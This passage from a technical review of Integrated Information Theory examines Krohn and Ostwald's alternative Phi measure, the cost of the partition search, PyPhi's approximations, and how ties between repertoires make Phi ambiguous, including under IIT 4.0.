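$$p_u(X_{t-1}) \prod_{i \in R} p(x_{t,i} \mid X_{t-1}) \prod_{j \in S} p(x_{t,j} \mid S_{t-1})$$

Mayner and colleagues do this in PyPhi one connection at a time. All the factors come from the original joint distribution, so the error does not affect Krohn and Ostwald's broader claim that this distribution is enough to compute Φ.

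### Cuts that create concepts

A cut occasionally creates or strengthens concepts, although it should destroy or weaken them. The *Magic Cuts* page of the PyPhi software's documentation has two worked examples.

In the first, three fully connected elements follow Rule 110, a cellular automaton in which an element's next state depends on its own state and on those of its neighbours. All three elements are off. The intact system has six concepts, one for each element and one for each pair, with a total φ of 1.875. One of the two equivalent minimum partitions cuts the connections from A and B to C. It has the following effects:

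- The pair AC loses its φ of 0.5.
- The φ of BC falls from 0.5 to 0.267.
- The triple ABC, which was not a concept before, gains a φ of 0.333.

The triple was reducible because the intact network never produces a state with exactly two elements off. If any two are off, the third must be off too, so cutting the third away loses no information about the past. After the partition, C depends only on its own previous state, turning on with probability 1/2 if it was off and 3/4 if it was on. The other two elements no longer determine C's state, so C's state adds information. Equation 53 would miss this new concept because it would also remove C's connection to itself.

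By Krohn and Ostwald's measure, this cut causes a net loss of 1.875 − 1.475 = 0.4, which combines a loss of 0.733 with a gain of 0.333. If the gain had equaled the loss, the measure would have been zero even though the cut rearranged half the concepts. IIT 3.0 takes into account how φ is redistributed among concepts, and PyPhi gives a Φ of 1.357.

The second case is a subsystem of three elements, A, B and E, in a five-element network that follows Rule 154. The minimum partition cuts the connections from A and E to B. The same three mechanisms are concepts before and after the cut, but the φ of AB rises from 0.179 to 0.214, which raises the total from 0.595 to 0.631. Equation 55 therefore gives a Φ of −0.036. PyPhi's distance stays positive, at 0.218 in the program's output, although the accompanying text gives 0.155. The subsystem is not the network's major complex, so this example does not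 produce a negative Φmax, but the replacement formula allows one.

Krohn and Ostwald discuss both cases and acknowledge that their Φ can become negative. They argue that the choice of partition is at fault, since a cut that creates concepts obviously makes a large difference and should not qualify as the minimum one. This leaves open whether the minimum partition should minimise the change to the repertoires, the change to the total φ, or some combination in which the intact system is an upper bound on both. In the March 2017 preprint, they suggested comparing the intact and partitioned joint distributions with an index of similarity, but they dropped this from the published article. The index would take little computation, because one could choose the cut before computing any concepts. However, a joint distribution covers all states of the system, while the concepts depend on the present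 one.

Adding up the absolute change in every mechanism's φ would prevent cancellation, giving 1.067 for the Rule 110 cut and 0.036 for the Rule 154 cut. But it would treat a concept as unchanged if its repertoires shifted while its φ stayed the same, as happens when one cuts c off from a and b in the three-gate network. Of the options so far, only the original distance accounts for changes in both φ and repertoires, but it brings back the dependence on tied repertoires that Krohn and Ostwald wanted to avoid.

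### The number of partitions

Searching for minimum partitions is what makes Φ so expensive. A set of $n$ variables has $2^{n-1}-1$ bipartitions: each variable can go into either part, which gives $2^n$ assignments, swapping the parts changes nothing, and one of the remaining splits has an empty part. A mechanism of $m$ elements with a purview of $z$ elements forms a set of $m+z$ variables. Summing over all mechanisms and purviews of a system of $D$ elements gives

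$$\sum_{m=1}^{D}\sum_{z=1}^{D}\binom{D}{m}\binom{D}{z}\left(2^{m+z-1}-1\right)=\frac{(3^D-1)^2}{2}-(2^D-1)^2$$

This is the number for one direction, causes or effects. For three elements it is 289, or 578 for both directions. Counting these for the intact network and each of its six one-way cuts gives 4,046, and the three two-element subsystems add another 414. For ten elements, the formula gives about 1.74 billion partitions per direction. There are 1,022 one-way cuts, so the full system requires about 3.6 trillion comparisons, not counting its subsystems.

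Mayner and colleagues state the complexity of PyPhi as $O(n\,53^n)$, so each additional element multiplies the work by more than fifty in the worst case. PyPhi reduces the work by immediately assigning a Φ of zero to any subsystem in which some elements cannot reach others. It also compares effect repertoires one element at a time, which is much faster than computing the general earth mover's distance. On 32 processor cores, a ring of three majority gates took about 1 second, a ring of five took 16 seconds, and a ring of seven took 2.75 hours. Mayner and colleagues put the practical limit at 10 to 12 elements.

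In the March 2017 preprint, Krohn and Ostwald put the limit at sets of "about 15-20 dimensions". This seems to refer to the variables in the set being divided, where each element appears twice, once for each time step. The figure therefore corresponds to roughly 8 to 10 elements, which fits experience with PyPhi.

Krohn and Ostwald propose two shortcuts in the preprint. The first is to use a few brain regions as the elements instead of neurons. This makes the calculation possible, but they concede that it sets aside the question of which scale has the strongest causal interactions. The second is to skip partitions that cut through highly connected elements, or hubs, on the assumption that such cuts make a large difference. Skipping partitions can never lower the computed φ, so any error would be an overestimate.

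Krohn and Ostwald reject Tegmark's restriction to partitions with equal halves because they say most bipartitions of a large set have equal halves, so the restriction saves little. That premise is false, since only 92,378 of the 524,287 bipartitions of a 20-element set (about 18%) have equal halves. But the number of equal bipartitions also grows exponentially with the size of the set, so the restriction would not have made the computation feasible for much larger systems.

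### Approximations

PyPhi offers two approximations of its own. "Cut one" considers only the $2n$ one-way cuts that isolate a single element, and can only overestimate Φ. "No new concepts" skips any mechanism that was not a concept in the intact system, so it ignores the kind of change seen in the Rule 110 example and can overestimate or underestimate Φ.

Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, tested both on 2,032 random networks of three to six threshold elements, covering 61,224 states. Each correlated almost perfectly with the exact Φ (r above 0.996). Using the Φ of the whole network instead of searching its subsystems was somewhat less accurate, but still explained about 88% of the variance in Φ across individual states.

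These correlations are weaker evidence about larger systems than they seem. For three elements, "cut one" is exact, because every possible cut isolates one element. For six it covers 12 of 62 cuts, and for ten only 20 of 1,022. The networks also had no self-connections, and a self-connection produced the new concept in PyPhi's first example. The speedups are also modest. "Cut one" reduced the time for the seven-gate ring from 2.75 hours to about 38 minutes, and Nilsen and colleagues conclude that the approximations allow only marginally larger networks.

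Substitutes for Φ that take less computing lose its connection to the network's present state. Nilsen and colleagues found that the number of states a network can reach correlates well with the highest Φ it has in any state (rank correlation 0.83), as does a measure based on the second version of IIT (0.82). None of the substitutes they computed from recorded activity gives a value for a particular state. Networks with low scores usually had a low maximum Φ, but the maximum Φ of networks with high scores varied widely.

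Larger systems require special assumptions. *Scaling Behaviour and Critical Phase Transitions in Integrated Information Theory* (Aguilera, 2019) studies large networks of identical units with uniform connections, where one can count the active units instead of listing every state. It also restricts each purview to the mechanism's own elements and relies on a minimum partition that isolates one unit, so its results concern a modified measure. *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi, 2018) presents a faster way to find the minimum partition when the measure is submodular, which roughly means that adding an element to a set contributes less the larger the set is.

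Faster hardware has done little against growth of this kind: in the 2026 sleep study, Onoda used only four elements.

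## Tied repertoires and the values Φ can take

The exclusion postulate admits only the cause and the effect with the largest φ, but several purviews can tie for the largest value, and the postulate does not determine which one counts. Krohn and Ostwald call this problem "quale underdetermination", after IIT's term for what a single concept contributes to an experience. A tie leaves open what the experience is like. It also leaves open how much consciousness there is, because the original Φ multiplies each φ by a distance between repertoires.

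### Three causes for one element

Krohn and Ostwald's main example is the cause of a=1 in the three-gate network. Element a is an OR gate, so a=1 rules out only the past state in which b and c were both off. The other three combinations are equally likely, so b and c were each on with probability 2/3. If the purview is past b alone, cutting it off from a returns this probability to 1/2, so φ is 1/6. Past c gives the same value. If the purview is both b and c, the cut that changes the repertoire least separates one of them from a, and φ is again 1/6.

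The three repertoires are not equally far from the uniform distribution. For b or c alone, one has to move 1/6 of the probability by one step. For b and c together, the excluded state (0,0) has to regain a probability of 1/4, taking 1/12 from each of the other three states. Two of these are one step away and the third is two steps away, so the distance is 1/3. The effect side has no tie: a=1 raises the probability that b comes on next from 1/4 to 1/2, a distance of 1/4. The concept's contribution to conceptual information is therefore one of two values:

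$$\frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{1}{6}+\frac{1}{4}\right)=\frac{5}{72}\approx 0.069 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{4}\right)=\frac{7}{72}\approx 0.097$$

Three of the network's other five concepts have ties too.

| Concept | Tied purviews | Contribution with a smaller purview | Contribution with the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| a=1 | past b; past c; both | 5/72 | 7/72 |
| b=0 | past a; past c; both | 5/72 | 7/72 |
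| c=0 | next a; next b; both | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| a=1, b=0 | past a and c; past b and c; all three | 3/16 | 1/4 |

With the largest purviews, conceptual information is 2.111 and Φ is 1.917, as in the 2014 paper. With the smaller ones, conceptual information is 1.931 and Φ is 1.743, provided one settles each tie the same way before and after a cut. The least damaging cut also changes, and removes the inputs to a or b instead of those to c.

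Some ties affect only the quality of the experience. Choosing past b or past c as the cause of a=1 gives the same contribution, but the first choice gives a repertoire in which b was probably on, and the second gives one in which c was. Since IIT equates the set of repertoires with the experience, these would be two different experiences with the same Φ.

### Rules for breaking ties

Krohn and Ostwald report that Oizumi and colleagues choose the larger purview because it specifies information about more elements for the same φ. For a=1, that purview is b and c together. The rule settles every tie in the three-gate network, but it fails when the largest tied purviews are the same size. Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, points out that Tononi had conceded this in a 2012 footnote, writing that in such cases "only one is realized as a concept, although which one is indeterminate".

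Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, give an example with three majority gates, A, B and C. Each gate receives input from all three and comes on if at least two of them were on. When all three are off, the mechanism made up of A and B has three past purviews, {A,B}, {A,C} and {B,C}, that tie for the highest φ, 1/6. Because of the symmetry, there is no reason to prefer one of them, and the PyPhi software takes the first one it encounters.

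Krohn and Ostwald propose the opposite rule, which is to choose the purview with the fewest elements. Oizumi and colleagues justify exclusion by the principle that causes should not be multiplied beyond necessity, and Krohn and Ostwald argue that a strict reading of it favours the smallest purview. For a=1 this eliminates the pair but leaves b and c tied. They would then choose the element that appears most often in the causes without ties. Three concepts have an untied cause, and past b belongs to all three of these cause purviews while past c belongs to only one, so they would choose b. They compare this to how a blaring sound or a blazing colour can dominate an experience.

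They admit that this second criterion may not resolve every tie, and it fails for another concept in the same network. The pair a=1, b=0 has two smallest cause purviews, {a,c} and {b,c}. Past a and past b each appear in all three untied cause purviews, so counting does not break the tie.

Moon objects that neither the larger-purview rule nor the smaller-purview rule settles every tie, and also asks why a mechanism should have only one cause and one effect. The exclusion axiom states that experiences do not overlap, but it is not clear how the exclusion postulate follows from this. The principle of not multiplying causes does not justify the postulate, because the fewest possible causes could still be two. Moon therefore offers a separate argument for why each mechanism must have exactly one repertoire per direction. Suppose a mechanism contributed two repertoires to a single experience, one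 producing red and the other blue. The two colours would overlap in the same part of the visual field, which the axiom forbids. They could not merge into purple, because in IIT only separate mechanisms can integrate information. If the two repertoires belonged to two experiences instead, those experiences would overlap by sharing a physical basis.

The last step is the weakest, because IIT already lets one element take part in many mechanisms without blending their concepts, so a shared basis does not obviously make two experiences overlap. But if the argument succeeds, ties become a more serious problem, because the theory then requires a unique repertoire and the maximum does not always determine one.

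Moon resolves ties by rejecting all the tied repertoires and taking the next highest value that belongs to only one. In IIT, to exist is to make a difference. If two past purviews yield the same φ, one can remove either without changing the mechanism's φ, so Moon concludes that neither makes a difference from the system's own point of view. This inference is doubtful. If either of two keys opens a door, one can throw away either key and still get in, but it does not follow that neither key opens the door. The rule also eliminates four of the original six concepts in the three-gate network. For a=1, every purview outside the tie has a φ of zero, so a=1 is no longer a concept, and the same happens to b=0, c=0 and the pair a=1, b=0.

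Moon also suggests that noise might break ties in real systems, but whether it does depends on the kind of noise. If the OR gate gives the wrong output with a small probability ε, all three purviews for a=1 have a φ of (1−2ε)/(6−4ε), so they remain tied. If only c sometimes fails to turn a on, past b becomes the only maximum, however rare the failures are. Under the larger-purview rule, the concept's contribution would then drop abruptly from 0.097 to about 0.069. A defender of the theory could reply that exact ties hardly ever occur in a brain, but would still have to explain why an arbitrarily small change in one connection should have this effect on consciousness.

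### Basing Φ on φ alone

Krohn and Ostwald's other response is to use their simpler Φ, the loss of total φ. It stays at 1.333 for the example network however one settles the ties, so the number is unambiguous, but it doesn't determine which repertoires describe the experience.

Their more general reason for the change is that a measure of the quantity of consciousness should, in their view, depend on how much a system integrates, not on what it integrates. They cite a remark by Oizumi and colleagues that some meditators reach a high level of awareness with little content, which would mean that level and content can vary separately.

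A defender of IIT could answer that the two are not separate in the theory, which identifies the experience with the whole set of concepts and uses Φ to measure how much a cut changes this set. On this view, a cut that gives a mechanism a different cause with the same φ has changed the experience, and a measure that leaves out this change is incomplete. The meditation example does not refute this, because an experience with few distinct objects may still correspond to a large set of concepts.

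Hanson and Walker show that the objection has practical consequences. They take an AND gate A and an OR gate B, both off, and each gate receives input from both gates. A has a φ of 1/6 and B has a φ of 1/4. Cutting the connection from A to B changes neither value, because A still affects its own next state and B still carries information about its own past. The total stays at 5/12, so Krohn and Ostwald's measure gives a Φ of zero. Cutting the connection from B to A gives the same result. Hanson and Walker consider zero the wrong value for this system because its gates clearly combine inputs from different sources. They mistakenly describe the measure as a sum over tied values, when it actually adds one φ per mechanism, but the measure does give zero here. PyPhi, which includes the distances, gives 0.090.

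One can also separate quantity from quality by adding measures. Barrett and colleagues suggest describing a state of consciousness by several quantities, such as the average Φ over time, how much the contents vary, and how complex their structure is. They apply this to a well-known objection to IIT, that a large enough grid of inactive logic gates can have an arbitrarily high Φ. On their account, such a grid would have only a minimal experience, of an empty space that never changes. They agree with Krohn and Ostwald that a high Φ does not imply a rich experience, but their proposal does not require removing the repertoires from Φ.

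### Admissible values in published networks

Hanson and Walker also calculated how much the ties matter for Φ as IIT 3.0 defines it. Their program, PyPhi-Spectrum, follows every option whenever purviews tie, producing one list of possible sets of concepts for the intact system and one for each cut system. It calculates Φ for every pairing of an intact set with a cut set and keeps each value that could be the minimum over all cuts. If one cut allows the values 0, 1 and 2 and another allows 1, 2 and 3, then 0, 1 and 2 are admissible, but 3 is not because the first cut always gives a lower value.

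For the AND and OR gates, the program finds 83 admissible values of Φ, including zero. Φ is zero when every tie is settled in favour of an element's own state, so that A's cause and effect are the past and future states of A, and likewise for B. None of the chosen repertoires then involves the connections between the gates, so cutting those connections changes nothing. Choosing the larger purviews instead makes Φ positive, because the same cuts then change the repertoires. Whether this system counts as conscious therefore depends on a choice that the postulates leave open.

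Hanson and Walker applied the program to ten networks of two to five elements, most of them from earlier publications. Only one network, a pair of elements that copy each other, has a single value of Φ. Three allow both zero and positive values: the AND and OR gates, a system of four noisy AND gates, and a three-element part of a model of the cell cycle in fission yeast. The yeast part has 244 admissible values between 0.00 and 0.83, and the published value is 0.09. The original study identified this part as one of three integrated subsystems that may be biologically important, a conclusion that does not hold if its Φ is zero.

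Hanson and Walker also tested the four proposed remedies on the ten networks. Choosing the smallest purview left most of the ambiguity. Moon's rule gave zero for many systems previously regarded as integrated. Choosing the largest purview gave a unique positive value every time, but they attribute this to the many two-input gates in their sample. With two inputs, the tied purviews are almost always each input alone and both together, so only one is largest. Their three-input majority gates still had a range of values.

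The number of admissible values probably overstates the problem. The program pairs every intact set of concepts with every cut set, so it includes cases in which the same tie is resolved one way before the cut and another way after it. A mechanism can then seem to change even though the cut did not affect it. Requiring a consistent rule for resolving ties would exclude these cases and shorten the lists of values. It would not remove the zero for the AND and OR gates, because choosing each element's own state is a consistent rule.

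Hanson and Walker's calculation does not support their further claim that ties become more common in larger systems. They compare n! purviews with at most n⁴ possible values of φ and conclude that the purviews must eventually outnumber the values, but a system of n elements has only 2ⁿ−1 purviews. They also greatly undercount the possible distributions, putting the number of ways to distribute n units of probability over n states at no more than n². There are already ten ways to distribute three units over three states. How often ties occur in large networks remains an open question.

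Krohn and Ostwald see a dilemma for IIT. If all the admissible values of Φ are correct, one system has many experiences at once, which contradicts the exclusion axiom. If only one is correct, the theory needs a further postulate to select it.

### Ties in IIT 4.0

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, replace the earth mover's distance with a measure they call intrinsic difference. Instead of comparing whole distributions, it considers one possible state of the purview at a time. For a mechanism $m$ and a possible effect state $z$, the intrinsic information is

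$$ii_e(m,z) = p(z \mid m)\,\log_2 \frac{p(z \mid m)}{p(z)}$$

The logarithm measures how much the mechanism raises the probability of the state above chance. The factor in front lowers the result if the mechanism leaves many other states possible. The mechanism's effect within a purview is the state with the highest value, and φ has the same form, but with the probability after the cut in the denominator. On the cause side, the logarithm compares how probable the mechanism's present state is with and without the proposed cause. Albantakis and colleagues argue that only this measure has three properties the postulates require: it is zero exactly when the system makes no difference, it rises or falls as it should when the system expands, and it refers to a specific state. It also needs no distance between states, which answers one of Barrett and Mediano's three objections to the earlier version.

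The new measure removes part of the tie for a=1. If b was on, a had to come on, whereas a has a 3/4 probability of being on when b's past state is unspecified. Given a=1, b was on with probability 2/3. The cause φ for past b is therefore 2/3 × log₂(4/3), or 0.277, and past c has the same value. For b and c together, three past states are equally probable, so the logarithm is multiplied by only 1/3 and φ falls to 0.138. This eliminates the larger purview, but b and c are still tied, as they were under Krohn and Ostwald's first rule.

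Another requirement of IIT 4.0 could decide between them. The system as a whole must select one cause state and one effect state, and a mechanism contributes only if its own cause and effect agree with these. The network state (1,0,0) has two possible predecessors, (1,1,0), in which b was on, and (0,0,1), in which c was on. Selecting either would settle the cause of a=1, but the two are equally probable and each has an intrinsic information of 1. According to Albantakis and colleagues, the system then specifies the state with the larger integrated information, but by their formulas this is 0.415 for both. They acknowledge that a mechanism's best state within a purview is "not always unique" either, and discuss ties in a supplement.

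They have rules for two other kinds of tie. If several partitions tie for the minimum, they use the one with the largest φ before normalisation. If several overlapping systems tie for the highest integrated information, none of them counts as conscious, and the next best system that is unique takes their place. The second rule resembles Moon's, applied to whole systems instead of repertoires, and has a similar drawback. If {A,B} and {B,C} tied for first place and {A,B,C} came next, the larger system would be conscious even though it is less integrated than either pair.

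The definition of Φ has also changed. A separate quantity, system φ, now determines which set of elements is conscious. Φ is then the sum of the φ values of the "distinctions" and "relations" in that system's structure, without a further cut. Distinctions correspond to the earlier concepts, and relations exist where the causes or effects of distinctions specify the same elements in the same state. The φ of a relation depends on how many elements overlap and on the weakest distinction involved.

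Like Krohn and Ostwald's conceptual information, the new Φ is a sum of φ values, but it does not separate quantity from quality. Whether b or c is the cause of a=1 can affect which other distinctions this one overlaps with, and so which relations enter the sum. An unresolved tie can therefore still change Φ as well as the structure that describes the experience.

A complete set of tie-breaking rules would give every finite model a single value, but it would not show that the rules are correct. Barrett and colleagues argue that even if a revised calculation were well defined for real physical systems, its supporters would still have to prove that no other calculation is consistent with the axioms.
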